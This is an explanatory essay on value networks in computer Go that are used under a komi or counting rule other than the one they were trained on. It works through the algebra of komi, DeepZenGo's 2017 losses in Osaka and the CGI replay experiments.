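# When a learned evaluator is used under a different objective from the one it was trained on

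## What a learned evaluator learns, and what a new scoring rule changes

A learned evaluator is a model trained to predict how well something will turn out, such as whether Black will win from a position in a board game or whether a person will approve of a chatbot's answer. Programs rely on these models because the real result comes late or is impractical to obtain. For example, a program choosing its next move in a game cannot play out every continuation, so it uses an estimate of where each one leads.

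Every evaluator learns under some scoring rule, which turns a finished game or answer into a result. (This is different from the "proper scoring rules" of statistics.) If the evaluator is then used under another rule, it still predicts the result under the old one. Developers have had this problem with Go programs that moved between tournaments with different rules, backgammon programs that learned from single games and then played matches, and reward models that grade language models' answers. In Go, the rule change can be as small as one number, and a line of algebra gives its exact effect.

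### Komi, margin and two ways of counting

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid, usually 19 by 19. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them and gain territory by surrounding empty points. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points, called the komi. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives the customary values as 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. The half point prevents draws. The margin is Black's points minus White's before komi, and Black wins if it exceeds the komi.

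The two traditions also count differently. Area scoring, the Chinese method, credits a player with living stones plus the empty points they surround. Territory scoring, the Japanese method, credits the surrounded empty points plus captured stones. The mathematics education site NRICH works through a finished game on a small 7-by-7 board. By area White has 26 points and Black 23, a margin of −3. By territory White has ten empty points and five prisoners against Black's eight and three, a margin of −4. The missing point comes from the number of stones each side played, 20 for Black and 19 for White. Leaving aside a few unusual positions,

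area margin = territory margin + (stones Black played − stones White played).

This is because every stone ends up either safe on the board, where area scoring counts it for its owner, or captured, where territory scoring counts it for the opponent. In an ordinary game, the bracket is 1 if Black plays last and 0 if White does, so the two methods usually agree on the winner.

### How a value network learns, and how a program uses it

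A value network is a neural network that takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from it or, more generally, the expected return. Value networks became famous through AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that presented AlphaGo, paired them with policy networks, which propose moves. Human game records were too few to train a value network safely, so, according to Wu and colleagues, AlphaGo's developers produced 30 million new games through self-play, in which a policy network plays against itself.

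The results of those games supply the training labels. If a game ends with Black five points ahead on the board and komi is 7.5, White has won, and any position taken from that game for training is labelled "loss for Black", however promising it looked for Black at the time. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the error between its prediction and the label. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe the same step for AlphaGo Zero, a successor that generated 4.9 million self-play games in about three days. A single label is a crude measure of Black's chances, but if wins count as 1 and losses as 0, the prediction that minimises squared error over many labels is their average, so the output moves towards the share of games that Black won from similar positions.

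The label is the same for a loss by half a point and a loss by thirty, and it doesn't record the komi that separated a win from a loss. A network that doesn't take komi as an input has a komi of 7.5 built in as a fixed assumption.

In play, the program combines the network with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and combines the estimates of the positions it reaches. AlphaGo's version, Monte Carlo tree search, starts from the current position, follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position, and uses the result to update the estimates for the positions along the path. It repeats this many times, mostly exploring the moves with the best estimates. AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging, with equal weight, the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout, a simulated game that a fast policy plays to the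 end and the program then scores. Because a rollout ends with a finished board to count, a programmer can adapt it to a new komi by editing one constant, but the value network has no such constant.

### Objective shift and input shift

An objective shift is a change in the scoring rule between training and use that gives the same input a different correct value. For example, if Black leads by 7 points on a finished Go board before komi, Black wins at a komi of 6.5 but loses at 7.5.

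An input shift changes which inputs the evaluator receives but not their correct values. A likely example comes from KataGo (2021), the notes to a book of 7-by-7 Go openings that the program KataGo computed. One line involves a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. In live analysis, KataGo misjudged the surrounding positions until the procedure that extends the book corrected its evaluations. The rules had not changed, but the position is strange, and the training games had probably seldom produced anything like it.

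The two problems also need different remedies. Training on more games with odd seki positions would plausibly help with the seki problem. Adding boards where Black leads by 7 points before komi would not help with the komi problem if the labels still assumed a komi of 7.5, because those boards would all be labeled as losses for Black.

Handicap games combine both kinds of shift. The weaker player takes Black and places several stones before White's first move, which creates positions that never occur in even games, and the komi falls to 0.5, which changes what counts as a win. If a network plays these games badly, its developers can't tell from the results alone which shift is responsible.

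### What one point of komi changes

Write M for the final margin, k for the komi and s for a position. Black's chance of winning from s is

V_k(s) = P(M > k | s).

A network that learned from games at 7.5 approximates V_7.5. In a game at 6.5 the correct value is V_6.5. Lowering the komi keeps all of Black's wins and adds the games in which M falls between the two values. M is a whole number, so that means the games in which M is exactly 7:

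V_6.5(s) − V_7.5(s) = P(M = 7 | s).

For now, this assumes that both sides play on from s the same way at either komi. Even a network trained perfectly at 7.5 komi is off by this amount at 6.5, and it always underestimates Black's chances.

Averaged over a set of games, the error equals f, the fraction of those games that end with M = 7. This average is the same at move 20 as at move 200, because correct probabilities for an event must average out to its frequency whenever one takes them. On the empty board the error is f in every game, but by the last move it is 0 in most games and 1 in the rest, so its mean square rises from f² to f. If f were 1 per cent (it was a little lower in the human games that Wu and colleagues collected), the mean square would rise a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, which would still look negligible on a chart of average accuracy.

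In a settled game with M = 7, however, the network's value for Black is near 0, while the correct value is 1. Such games occur at the top level. DeepZenGo, a leading Japanese program, lost one to the professional Mi Yuting in 2017.

The mismatch affects the choice of moves as well as the estimate. Wu and colleagues describe a position at a komi of 6.5 in which Black is to move and best play gives Black a 7-point lead before komi. Some moves keep the 7 points and win, while others lose a point and may lose the game. A network trained at a komi of 7.5 rates them all near 0 per cent, so its output gives the search almost no way to tell them apart. If White is to move, the network rates every move that holds Black's lead at 7 as a win for White, so the search has no reason to look for the extra points White actually needs.

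Rollouts can compensate for this error. If they are accurate and use the right komi, averaging the network's value with the rollout result gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for a winning Black move and (0 + 0)/2 = 0 for a losing one, so the search can easily tell them apart. Wu and colleagues offer this as a reason why most programs could use networks trained with a komi of 7.5 in games with a komi of 6.5. The explanation is reasonable for programs built like AlphaGo, but it depends on the quality of the rollouts, and AlphaGo Zero and the programs modelled on it don't use them.

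### Why crossing 7 matters and crossing 6 rarely does

By the same reasoning, lowering komi from 6.5 to 5.5 should change Black's chances by P(M = 6 | s). Under area scoring, that probability is almost zero. If each of the 361 points on a full board belongs to one player or the other, the two areas add up to an odd number, so their difference is also odd. As NRICH points out, a split of 184 to 177 gives a lead of 7 and a split of 183 to 178 gives a lead of 5, so a lead of 6 is impossible.

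Seki is the exception. In the forum thread *Question regarding AGA vs Territory/Area scoring*, HermanHiddema gives the example of two opposed groups that each have one eye (an enclosed empty point), with a single empty point between them that neither player can safely fill. That point belongs to neither player, and an odd number of such points makes the margin even. Even margins are rare, and Wu and colleagues found them in only 1.5 per cent of their self-play games.

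The pattern is clear in the output of their own network, which gives a separate estimate for each komi. The figures below come from one position in a human game. By the relation above, each change in the estimate is also the probability the network implicitly assigns to that exact margin.

| Komi lowered | Margin that switches to a Black win | Rise in Black's estimated chance (percentage points) |
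|---|---|---|
| 9.5 to 8.5 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 8.5 to 7.5 | 8 | less than 0.1 |
| 7.5 to 6.5 | 7 | 8.4 |
| 6.5 to 5.5 | 6 | less than 0.1 |
| 5.5 to 4.5 | 5 | 8.7 |
| 4.5 to 3.5 | 4 | 0.1 |

The 8.4 points for a margin of 7 are far above the average over all games. This position is close, and the network learned from games played to the end, whereas human players often resign before counting the score.

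Go officials have had to work around the same gap. In 2002, China raised its komi from the equivalent of 5.5 straight to 7.5. *History of Topics 2002* (2002), from Japan's main professional Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, explains that this was because Chinese rules have no equivalent of 6.5. Under territory scoring, 6.5 is a separate step between 5.5 and 7.5.

This causes problems for a network that learned under area scoring and then plays under Japanese rules. Another forum thread, *What is the theoretical perfect komi under area scoring?*, lists the usual correspondence, in which territory margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become area margins of 1, 3, 3 and 5. By the same pattern, territory margins of 6 and 7 both become 7. At a Japanese komi of 6.5, Black loses with a margin of 6 and wins with a margin of 7. A network for area scoring treats both as losses if its komi is 7.5 and both as wins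 if it is 6.5. No choice of area komi can separate the two results, because their area margins are the same.

Developers still had a practical reason to train under area scoring. KataGo's author, lightvector, notes in the thread *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?* that area scoring lets a program play on and capture every dead stone without affecting the result, so a computer can score the board automatically. Under territory scoring, a player can lose points by making those extra moves inside their own territory.

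The counting rule can also change which move is best. The KataGo notes show a late position on a 7-by-7 board in which Black can either probe inside White's group or simply connect. Under Japanese rules, Black finishes 6 points ahead before komi with either move. Under Chinese rules, Black finishes 7 ahead after the probe but only 5 ahead after the connection, because White can delay two defensive moves until all the neutral points are full and so gain an extra stone. This also breaks the usual correspondence between the two counts, since a territory margin of 6 becomes an area margin of 5. A perfect evaluator for the Japanese game would rate the two moves equally, but under Chinese rules with a komi of 6.5, only the probe wins.

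### When the players know the new rule

So far we have changed the komi while assuming that play stays the same. But the distribution of M depends on the players and their objective.

In May 2017 AlphaGo, playing White, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by half a point at a komi of 7.5. Ke Jie was therefore 7 points ahead before komi, and would win a recount at 6.5, but hardly anyone who watched would accept that verdict. *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (Garlock, 2017) reports that the commentator Michael Redmond had AlphaGo ahead from fairly early in the game. In VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis explains that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin. With a komi of 7.5, holding Black to a 7-point lead was as good as holding Black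 to a 1-point lead. Because a 7-point lead would have won Black the game at 6.5, a version of AlphaGo built for that komi would have looked for other moves.

To keep the two effects apart, write P_j for probabilities when both players aim to win at komi j. The full change in Black's chances is then

P_6.5(M > 6.5 | s) − P_7.5(M > 7.5 | s) = P_7.5(M = 7 | s) + [P_6.5(M > 6.5 | s) − P_7.5(M > 6.5 | s)].

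The single term on the right is the result of re-scoring the old games, and it is never negative. The bracket measures the change in play, and it can be positive or negative because Black and White both adapt. The bracket is zero once no moves remain, so re-scoring is exact for a finished board but only approximate for an opening.

Go players were arguing about the size of that bracket long before value networks existed. *Komi Statistics* (van Rongen, 2002) examined more than 7,000 professional games at a komi of 5.5, mostly from Japan and Korea, where players count by territory and even margins are ordinary. Black had won 53.6 per cent of the games, including 2.9 per cent by exactly half a point, so re-scoring at 6.5 left Black with 50.7 per cent. In the discussion that followed, Robert Jasiek called it very unrealistic to assume that no player would change strategy. He argued that a professional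 has little reason to reduce a loss from 1.5 points to 0.5, but every reason to turn a loss by 0.5 into a win. Bill Spight, who had written that komi affects play, was surprised to find that the median margin in older Japanese data was 7 points at both 4.5 and 5.5 komi. That is evidence against a large shift in the whole distribution, but it does not really answer Jasiek, because his point concerns the few games right at the threshold, and a change in those would not show up in the median.

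Japan's switch to a komi of 6.5 offers a rough test. By the Nihon Ki-in's count, Black won 51.86 per cent of about 15,000 games between 1996 and 2001. The Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2005* (2005) records that White won 49.48 per cent of 1,042 games in the first seven months of 2005, when the new komi was well established. Black's share was therefore 50.52 per cent, a drop of about 1.3 percentage points, where van Rongen's half-point games would suggest 2.9. The standard error for 1,042 games is about 1.5 points, so these figures cannot show whether the drop was smaller because Black adapted. A later comparison is closer to what re-scoring alone would predict. In November 2017 the game database behind Go4Go's *Komi statistics* showed Black winning 50.58 per cent of games at 6.5 and 47.38 per cent at 7.5, a gap of 3.2 points, although those games came from different events and probably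 used different counting rules.

Among humans, then, re-scoring seems a decent first guess at overall win rates. It calls for more caution with programs that maximise only the probability of winning. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, observe that such programs choose inferior moves when ahead and often win by a small margin. The komi a program was playing for therefore influences the game, and re-scoring at another komi does not remove that influence. Morandin and colleagues make a related objection to the shortcut of playing each self-play game to the end once and scoring it under many komi. This gives correct values only if the players converge on perfect play for points, whereas playing separate games at each komi requires only perfect play for the win. They add that the separate games would in theory number in the millions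 for every value of komi.

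## DeepZenGo at the 2017 World Go Championship

In March 2017 the Nihon Ki-in invited three leading professionals and one program to a tournament in Osaka. The Nihon Ki-in's *The World Go Championship in Osaka!* introduces the professionals as Iyama Yuta, holder of six major Japanese titles; Mi Yuting, winner of the Chinese qualifier; and Park Junghwan, the top player in Korea. The program, DeepZenGo (Zen) by Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, combined a value network with rollouts, as AlphaGo did. The event used Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5, but Zen's developers had trained the value network under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5.

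### The loss to Mi Yuting

Zen played White against Mi on 21 March and resigned after 283 moves, according to the game list in *World Go Championship 2017*. The online broadcast showed Zen's estimate of its chances. About five hours into the game, pookpooi posted the current figures, 84 per cent for Zen and 16 per cent for Mi, in the forum thread *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017*. In *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, Morawiecki (2017) told a mailing list of Go programmers that Zen had shown 84 per cent in the endgame, when it was already quite clearly two or three points behind.

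Kato replied on the list that there would be "some error in close games" under Japanese rules with 6.5 komi, because the network had learned under Chinese rules with 7.5 komi. The team had known this but thought such games too unlikely to matter, and had postponed a correction that was "not so easy". Another Go programmer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, estimated that retraining would take only two to four weeks of computing and thought the main obstacle was getting game data for other komi values.

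Records of human games seem to support the team's judgment. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 6.5-komi games that Wu and colleagues collected ended with the one margin that changes the result. But in those games both players were playing for the same komi. In the mailing-list discussion, Ingo Althöfer described experiments with Monte Carlo search in games where both sides could win by their own rules, as if Black assumed a komi of 5.5 and White 7.5. The games ended rather often with a score that each side counted as a win.

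Something similar could happen in Osaka. Mi needed a lead of at least 7 points before komi, while Zen's network rated any Black lead up to 7 as a win for White, so a lead of exactly 7 would win the game for Mi while the network rated it as a win for Zen. Althöfer gave no frequencies, and Mi was not a program, but the team had reason to expect more games with this margin than human records suggest.

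### How much one point can explain

Kato's explanation gets the direction of the error right, since a network trained at 7.5 overestimates White at 6.5 and Zen was White.

The size of the overestimate is harder to explain. As the previous section showed, the overestimate equals the probability that Black finishes exactly 7 points ahead. Suppose White's true chance was 10 per cent when Zen's estimate was 84 per cent. The mismatch could explain the whole gap only if Black had a 74 per cent chance of finishing exactly 7 points ahead. That is possible late in a game, when few points remain to play for, but White would then most likely be half a point behind, not two or three. If Black leads by 9, White is 2.5 points behind at a komi of 6.5 and 1.5 points behind at 7.5, so an accurate network would rate White as losing under either komi.

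The rollouts make the 84 per cent even harder to explain. Bill Spight later recalled, with some uncertainty, that Zen had scored them with the correct komi of 6.5. If so, averaging accurate rollouts equally with the network, as AlphaGo did, would have given White only 50 per cent even on a finished board with Black 7 points ahead before komi. To reach 84 per cent, Zen would have needed to give the network at least 84 per cent of the weight, unless the rollouts were also wrong. Kato did not give Zen's actual weighting on the list.

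The reports may be imprecise. Morawiecki was relaying the opinion of professional commentators, and neither he nor pookpooi gave a move number, so the 84 per cent and the two- or three-point deficit may belong to slightly different moments. Wu and colleagues cite the game as a real case in which the choice between a komi of 6.5 and 7.5 decided the result. That would require a lead of exactly 7 points before komi, but Zen resigned, so there was no final count to check.

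Zen may also have missed a tactical move. In a later part of *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017*, a strong amateur called Bohdan reported that another program, Leela, could not find a clever move at F19 even after 500,000 simulations. He wondered whether Zen had overlooked it too, and so left the area undefended. This is only a guess based on a different program, but a missed tactic could easily lose Zen two or three points at any komi.

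A general weakness in the endgame is another possible explanation. Zen had lost a three-game match to the veteran champion Cho Chikun in November 2016. The American Go E-Journal quotes Michael Redmond as saying that in the first game Zen played a professional-level opening and middle game "but lost in the endgame". However, the Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2017* shows that this match also used Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5, so the loss could be due to either a weak endgame or the same mismatch.

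Better evidence that the mismatch affected real games comes from the *DeepZenGo thread*, a forum discussion of the program's online games. The user johnsmith pointed out that Zen normally resigned when it was losing, but had just played on to a half-point loss under Japanese rules. Johnsmith took this as a sign that Zen was still counting by Chinese rules. Half a point is also the most that White can be behind under Japanese rules in an ordinary game while a perfect network for Chinese rules with 7.5 komi still shows a win.

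The mismatch may well have contributed to the loss to Mi. But if White really was two or three points behind when Zen showed 84 per cent, some other error must have been involved.

### Komi or counting

Later accounts disagree about whether the mismatch in scoring rules or the mismatch in komi caused the trouble. In December 2017 lightvector, KataGo's author, recalled that Zen had gone wrong in close games because its network had learned only under area scoring. Spight, also writing from memory, replied that the problem was the komi.

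We can separate the two by changing one at a time. The table below gives the result for Black, using the usual correspondence between territory and area leads, which leaves out seki and a few other exceptions.

| Black's territory lead | Same lead by area | Area, 7.5 (Zen's training) | Area, 6.5 | Territory, 7.5 | Territory, 6.5 (the event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | loss | loss | loss | loss |
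| 6 | 7 | loss | win | loss | loss |
| 7 | 7 | loss | win | loss | win |
| 8 | 9 | win | win | win | win |

Switching from area to territory scoring while keeping the komi at 7.5 changes none of the results. The network's error on a lead of 7 therefore comes from the komi, as Spight remembered. But retraining at 6.5 under area scoring would only have moved the error from a lead of 7 to a lead of 6. So lightvector was right that training under area scoring left the team without an exact fix.

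An ordinary game can expose the error only if White takes the last neutral point. Yakago's *What about the komi discussion, now that KataGo is coming* describes Chinese rules with 7.5 komi as equivalent to Japanese rules with either 6.5 or 7.5, depending on who takes that point. If Black takes it, Black's territory lead is even, so 6.5 and 7.5 give the same winner. If White takes it, the lead is odd and can be 7, in which case only 7.5 matches the Chinese result.

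Seki can produce larger differences. *A mysterious corner*, another forum discussion, describes a seki in which White gains two points more under Chinese counting than under Japanese counting, because Japanese rules do not credit the eyes. If a board contained such a seki, the two counts otherwise agreed, and Black led by 9 points under Japanese rules, Black would lead by only 7 under Chinese rules. White would then be 2.5 points behind in the actual game but winning under the rules the network had learned. This would fit the reports of the Mi game, but neither Kato nor the observers mentioned a seki in it.

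### The overnight repair

The team had no time to train another network before the next day's game, so it changed the rollouts instead. On 22 March, Kato wrote that the team had set komi to 5.5 that day and that this seemed to have worked. Wu and colleagues explain that the team changed komi only in the rollouts, so that combining them with a network trained for 7.5 would make the program behave as if komi were 6.5.

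The algebra shows why this is a reasonable idea. Let M be Black's territory lead at the end of the game. In ordinary games, the previous table lets us treat the network as one for territory scoring at 7.5. If the rollouts also count territory, and both estimates are accurate, their average is

½V_5.5(s) + ½V_7.5(s) = V_6.5(s) + ½[P(M = 6 | s) − P(M = 7 | s)].

Early in a game, leads of 6 and 7 are about equally likely, so the bracket is close to zero and the average is nearly correct. With rollouts at 6.5, the average would be V_6.5(s) − ½P(M = 7 | s) and would always underestimate Black. The repair therefore removes most of the average bias.

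On a finished board, however, one of the two probabilities can be 1 and the other 0, and then nothing cancels. The next table gives Black's value on such a board, where 1 is a win and 0 is a loss.

| Black's lead before komi | Rollout at 5.5 | Network at 7.5 | Repaired average | Average with rollouts at 6.5 | Correct value at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
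| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The repaired average gives leads of 6 and 7 the same value, although Black loses with a lead of 6 and wins with a lead of 7. Changing the weights doesn't help, because if the network has weight w, both leads get a value of 1 − w. With equal weights, rollouts at 6.5 would have given the two leads values of 0 and 0.5, so in this respect the repair made the evaluation worse.

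In return, the repaired average gave both colours a margin of safety. White wins the real game if Black's lead is 6 or less, but the average gives White full value only at 5 or less. Black needs a lead of 7 but gets full value only at 8. The search therefore favours taking an extra point when one is available, which is useful in a program that otherwise gives points away. But if the only choice is between a Black lead of 6 and one of 7, the average gives the search no basis for choosing.

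All of this assumes that the rollouts counted territory, which Kato did not say. If they counted area, the repair would have changed almost nothing, because area leads of exactly 6 are rare. Detlef Schmicker, who had trained a value network for the program Oakfoam, treated komi of 5.5 and 6.5 as a single category for this reason, calling them "not very different" under Chinese scoring.

Spight suggested that training under Chinese rules with a komi of 7 might have been better, so that an area lead of 7 would be a draw. If a draw counts as half a win, a perfect network trained this way gives exactly the values in the "repaired average" column. The rollouts would need no adjustment, but the network still could not distinguish 6 from 7.

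### A different error against Park Junghwan

Zen had White again on 22 March, with the repair in place, and lost to Park by resignation after 347 moves. Onlookers thought the same problem had recurred. Morawiecki wrote that Zen had been winning and then began giving points away in the endgame, and he asked Kato whether komi was the cause again.

Kato instead traced the loss to errors that began when Zen evaluated three black stones near the upper left as dead, although White could not capture them. Once its search revealed this, Zen played several bad moves inside White's own territory. Kato attributed these to the horizon effect, in which a program with limited lookahead makes delaying moves that only push a loss beyond the point where its search stops. The value network then rated a group of white stones in the upper left as alive because their shape resembled a seki, although Black could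 capture them.

The rollouts did not correct this mistake, because capturing the stones took many moves. Averaging helps when accurate rollouts offset the network's error, but here, unlike in the komi problem, both estimates were wrong in the same direction. The mistake also did not depend on what counted as a win, since the white stones were just as capturable with a komi of 7.5 as with 6.5. It looks more like the effect of an unfamiliar position, though Kato did not say how often such shapes had appeared in training.

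Kato also ran a small test on move 234, R18, the first of Zen's strange moves. When Kato gave the program the same position afresh, with two minutes to think, it always chose H14, which looked normal. In the real game, Zen had much more time and had built a very large search tree. Kato tentatively suggested that the deeper search had found a path to the false seki, which appeared to guarantee a win, and that Zen had played R18 to reach it. If so, more lookahead made the choice worse, because it gave the program more chances to find a position that the evaluator overrated.

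In the mailing-list discussion, Kato reported no such test for the Mi game. The explanation for that loss was based on a fault the team already knew about.

### The win over Iyama Yuta

On 23 March Zen took Black and beat Iyama by resignation after 235 moves. According to the forum user ewan1971, Redmond put Zen about ten points ahead towards the end, which forced Iyama to start a ko, a fight over repeated captures, that he had no hope of winning. With a lead that size, rollouts using a komi of 5.5 and a network trained for 7.5 would both evaluate the position as a win for Black, so the game did not test the repair. Another user, Uberdude, wondered whether Zen would have kept its lead if Iyama had played to the end, because Zen tended to lose points when ahead. Zen finished third of the four players.

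## How much a one-point change in komi costs: the CGI experiments

Kato's team expected games decided by the mismatch in komi to be too rare to matter. Wu and colleagues measured the mismatch's effect using CGI, a Go program from National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. Like AlphaGo, CGI averages the estimates of a value network and rollouts with equal weight. Its value network has a separate output for each komi, so the researchers could run the program with the right komi or the wrong one and compare the results.

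### How often half a point decides a game

Raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5 changes the winner only if Black leads by exactly 7 points before komi, which is a half-point win for Black at 6.5. Wu and colleagues found this result in 0.78 per cent of 6.5-komi games from KGS, an online Go server, in one count and 0.68 per cent in another. They do not explain the difference. If the first count used their benchmark set of 10,000 games between strong amateurs, its standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

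Both figures appear to be shares of all games, including those that ended in resignation, where nobody counted the score. Half-point wins must therefore make up a larger share of the games played to the end.

The network's own outputs suggest how much more common a lead of exactly 7 is in CGI's self-play games than on KGS. On an empty board, the network gives Black about a 50 per cent chance of winning at a komi of 7.5 and 63 per cent at 0.5. This implies that Black finishes ahead by 1 to 7 points in about 13 per cent of games. Under area scoring nearly all of those leads are 1, 3, 5 or 7, so a lead of exactly 7 should occur in roughly 3 per cent of games, about four times the KGS figure. Part of the gap arises because KGS uses Japanese rules, which split the games with an area lead of 7 between territory leads of 6 and 7. Resignations on KGS could explain much of the rest, because CGI's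 self-play games always continued until every point had an owner.

### Replaying 2,630 half-point games

Rare games could still matter if a program with the wrong komi lost all of them. To test this, Wu and colleagues collected 2,630 KGS games that Black had won by half a point at a komi of 6.5. They went back ten moves from the end of each game and had two versions of CGI finish it, with one second per move. One version used the network's output for a komi of 6.5 and the other used the output for 7.5. The two versions played each position twice, swapping colours.

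The 6.5 version, which had the right komi, won 51.52 per cent of the games, with a margin of error of 1.22 points. It won about 2,710 games and the 7.5 version won about 2,550. The 6.5 version won both games from 80 more positions than the 7.5 version did, a difference of about 3 per cent of the positions.

The wrong komi lowered the win rate by 1.52 percentage points in a kind of game that makes up 0.68 per cent of the total. This lowers the overall win rate by roughly 0.01 percentage points, or one game in ten thousand, so on these figures Kato's team was right not to hurry.

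Wu and colleagues had expected a small effect, partly because human players still make mistakes in the last ten moves, so many of the starting positions probably would not have given Black exactly a 7-point lead with best play. If one colour was clearly winning at either komi, that colour would usually win both games, and each version would win once. Such positions bring the result closer to 50 per cent, however badly one version misjudges a 7-point lead.

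The score is still uncertain at this stage. In another of their tests, near the end of 7.5-komi games, the network predicted Black's lead exactly in 32 per cent of games and to within 3 points in about 75 per cent. Human error explains only some of the misses. Others came from the network's own mistakes and from the difference between Japanese and Chinese counting.

Their other reason is that rollouts scored at the right komi compensate for the network's error. They compensate most late in the game, when a rollout has few moves left in which to make errors. On an empty board, the rollouts' win rate changed much less with komi than the network's did, so they would offset little of the error there.

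The replay therefore tested the wrong komi under fairly favorable conditions. It started where rollouts are most reliable, and it could not detect any points that might have been lost earlier in the game because of the wrong komi.

### Programs without rollouts

AlphaGo Zero and its imitators have no rollouts to fall back on. Morandin and colleagues state that programs trained only at a komi of 7.5 cannot be used at 6.5. Their follow-up paper, *SAI* (2019), explains the underlying weakness, which is that the win rate cannot distinguish the best moves from inferior ones when it is very high or very low. A network trained at 7.5 has this problem at a komi of 6.5 whenever Black leads by 7 points before komi in a settled position.

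A value network trained at one komi can still help at another, so "cannot be used" is too strong. While a game is still open, an extra point improves Black's chances at either komi, so the outputs for the two komi should rank most moves in the same order. The ranking becomes less reliable when the network is nearly certain of the result. Even then, its estimates may differ slightly from move to move, and a search that reaches the end of the game can score the finished board with the right komi.

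Wu and colleagues did not repeat the match with the rollouts switched off, so it is unknown how much these things help. The disadvantage should be larger without rollouts than in their replay, but the 51.52 per cent result gives little indication of how much larger.

### The error curves at 6.5 and 0.5 komi

Wu and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with the results of human games, move by move. They coded a Black win as 1 and a Black loss as −1, and measured error as half the average squared difference between prediction and result. A prediction of 50 per cent, coded as 0, gives an error of 0.5 whoever wins, and a completely confident prediction of the wrong winner gives an error of 2.

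Suppose using 7.5 instead of the real komi changes the winner in a fraction f of games. By the reasoning in the first section, the wrong komi should add about 2f² to the error on an empty board and about 2f once games are settled. The table gives these estimates for the two kinds of KGS game that Wu and colleagues tested.

| Komi in the game | Games with a different winner at 7.5 | Expected extra error, empty board | Expected extra error, settled games |
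|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.78% | 0.0001 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 5.33% | 0.006 | 0.107 |

For comparison, the networks' average error in 7.5-komi games was about 0.35. The 5.33 per cent covers seven leads, from 1 to 7 points, an average of 0.76 per cent for each. That is close to the 0.78 per cent for a lead of 7 in the other set, so the number of affected games seems to grow roughly in proportion to the error in komi.

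In the 6.5-komi games, Wu and colleagues compared the 6.5 output with a separate network whose only output was for 7.5. The 6.5 output had a slightly lower error, and they think the gap is small because half-point wins are rare.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of komi than it appears. The network with many outputs was already slightly better in 7.5-komi games, where both networks had the right komi (0.348 against 0.354). Also, as the first section explained, a network trained under area scoring treats territory leads of 6 and 7 alike. In these games, the 6.5 output is therefore wrong when Black loses by half a point, and the 7.5 output is wrong when Black wins by half a point. If the two results are about equally common, the errors cancel in the average, and the curves would lie close together even if half-point games were frequent.

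The 0.5-komi games offer a clearer test because the 0.5 output goes wrong in this way only when the players are level before komi, while a network for 7.5 gets seven different leads wrong. After about move 150, as expected, the 0.5 output had the lower error and the 7.5 network became less accurate as the games went on.

Early in the game, however, the output for the correct komi had the larger error, starting at about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the network with the wrong komi.

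The 0.5 output's error starts high because the players in these games are usually unevenly matched. A komi of 0.5 is customary when the players are one rank apart, and the stronger player takes White. The network predicted that Black would win 63 per cent of games, but Black won 39.88 per cent. Those two numbers give an error of 0.59, which accounts for almost all of the starting error. If Black had won 63 per cent, the 0.5 output's error would have started at 0.47 and been lower than the other network's from the first move.

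The 63 per cent may have been a reasonable estimate for equal players, since in self-play the same policy plays both sides. When players of different strength finish the game, Black's chances change but the position and the scoring rule do not, so the difference in strength is neither an input shift nor an objective shift. The network with the wrong komi looked better only because its prediction of 50 per cent happened to be nearer to 39.88. By move 150 the board shows much of what the stronger player has gained, so that network's advantage fades and its error in komi becomes visible.

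Anyone who looked only at the first hundred moves would have concluded that the wrong komi was better. This kind of test needs evenly matched players, or at least a correction for differences in their strength.

### Why win-maximising programs drift towards narrow wins

The estimate of one game in ten thousand depends on how often human games end with Black exactly 7 points ahead. Programs that maximise their chance of winning are likely to produce that margin more often, because they have little reason to protect a large lead.

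*On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations* (Althofer, 2008) isolated this behaviour in a simple race. Each player has one stone in a separate lane and moves it one or two squares per turn. The first to reach the end wins. Moving two squares is always at least as good as moving one, and a single step at the start of an even-length lane wastes a turn.

Both players chose their moves by playing random games after each option and taking the option that won most often. Black moved first and had 6 squares to cover, while White's distance varied. The table shows the results with 64 random games per option.

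| Squares White must cover | Black's wins in 10,000 games | Games in which Black wasted the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 9,991 | 6 |
| 7 | 10,000 | 32 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 438 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 2,339 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,453 |

When White had 5 squares to cover, a single step would have lost Black a won game, and Black never took one. With 10 squares, Black wasted the first move almost half the time, because both options won nearly every random game and chance largely decided which scored higher. Baudiš (2011) likewise attributes poor moves in very lopsided Go positions to a low signal-to-noise ratio.

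With 64 random games per option, this lax play rarely lost Black the game. When White had 6 squares to cover, Black lost only 9 of 10,000 games that perfect play would have won. Black lost more often with fewer random games. At 16 per option, Black won 9,557 games when White had 5 squares to cover but only 9,264 when White had 6, although the second race should be easier for Black.

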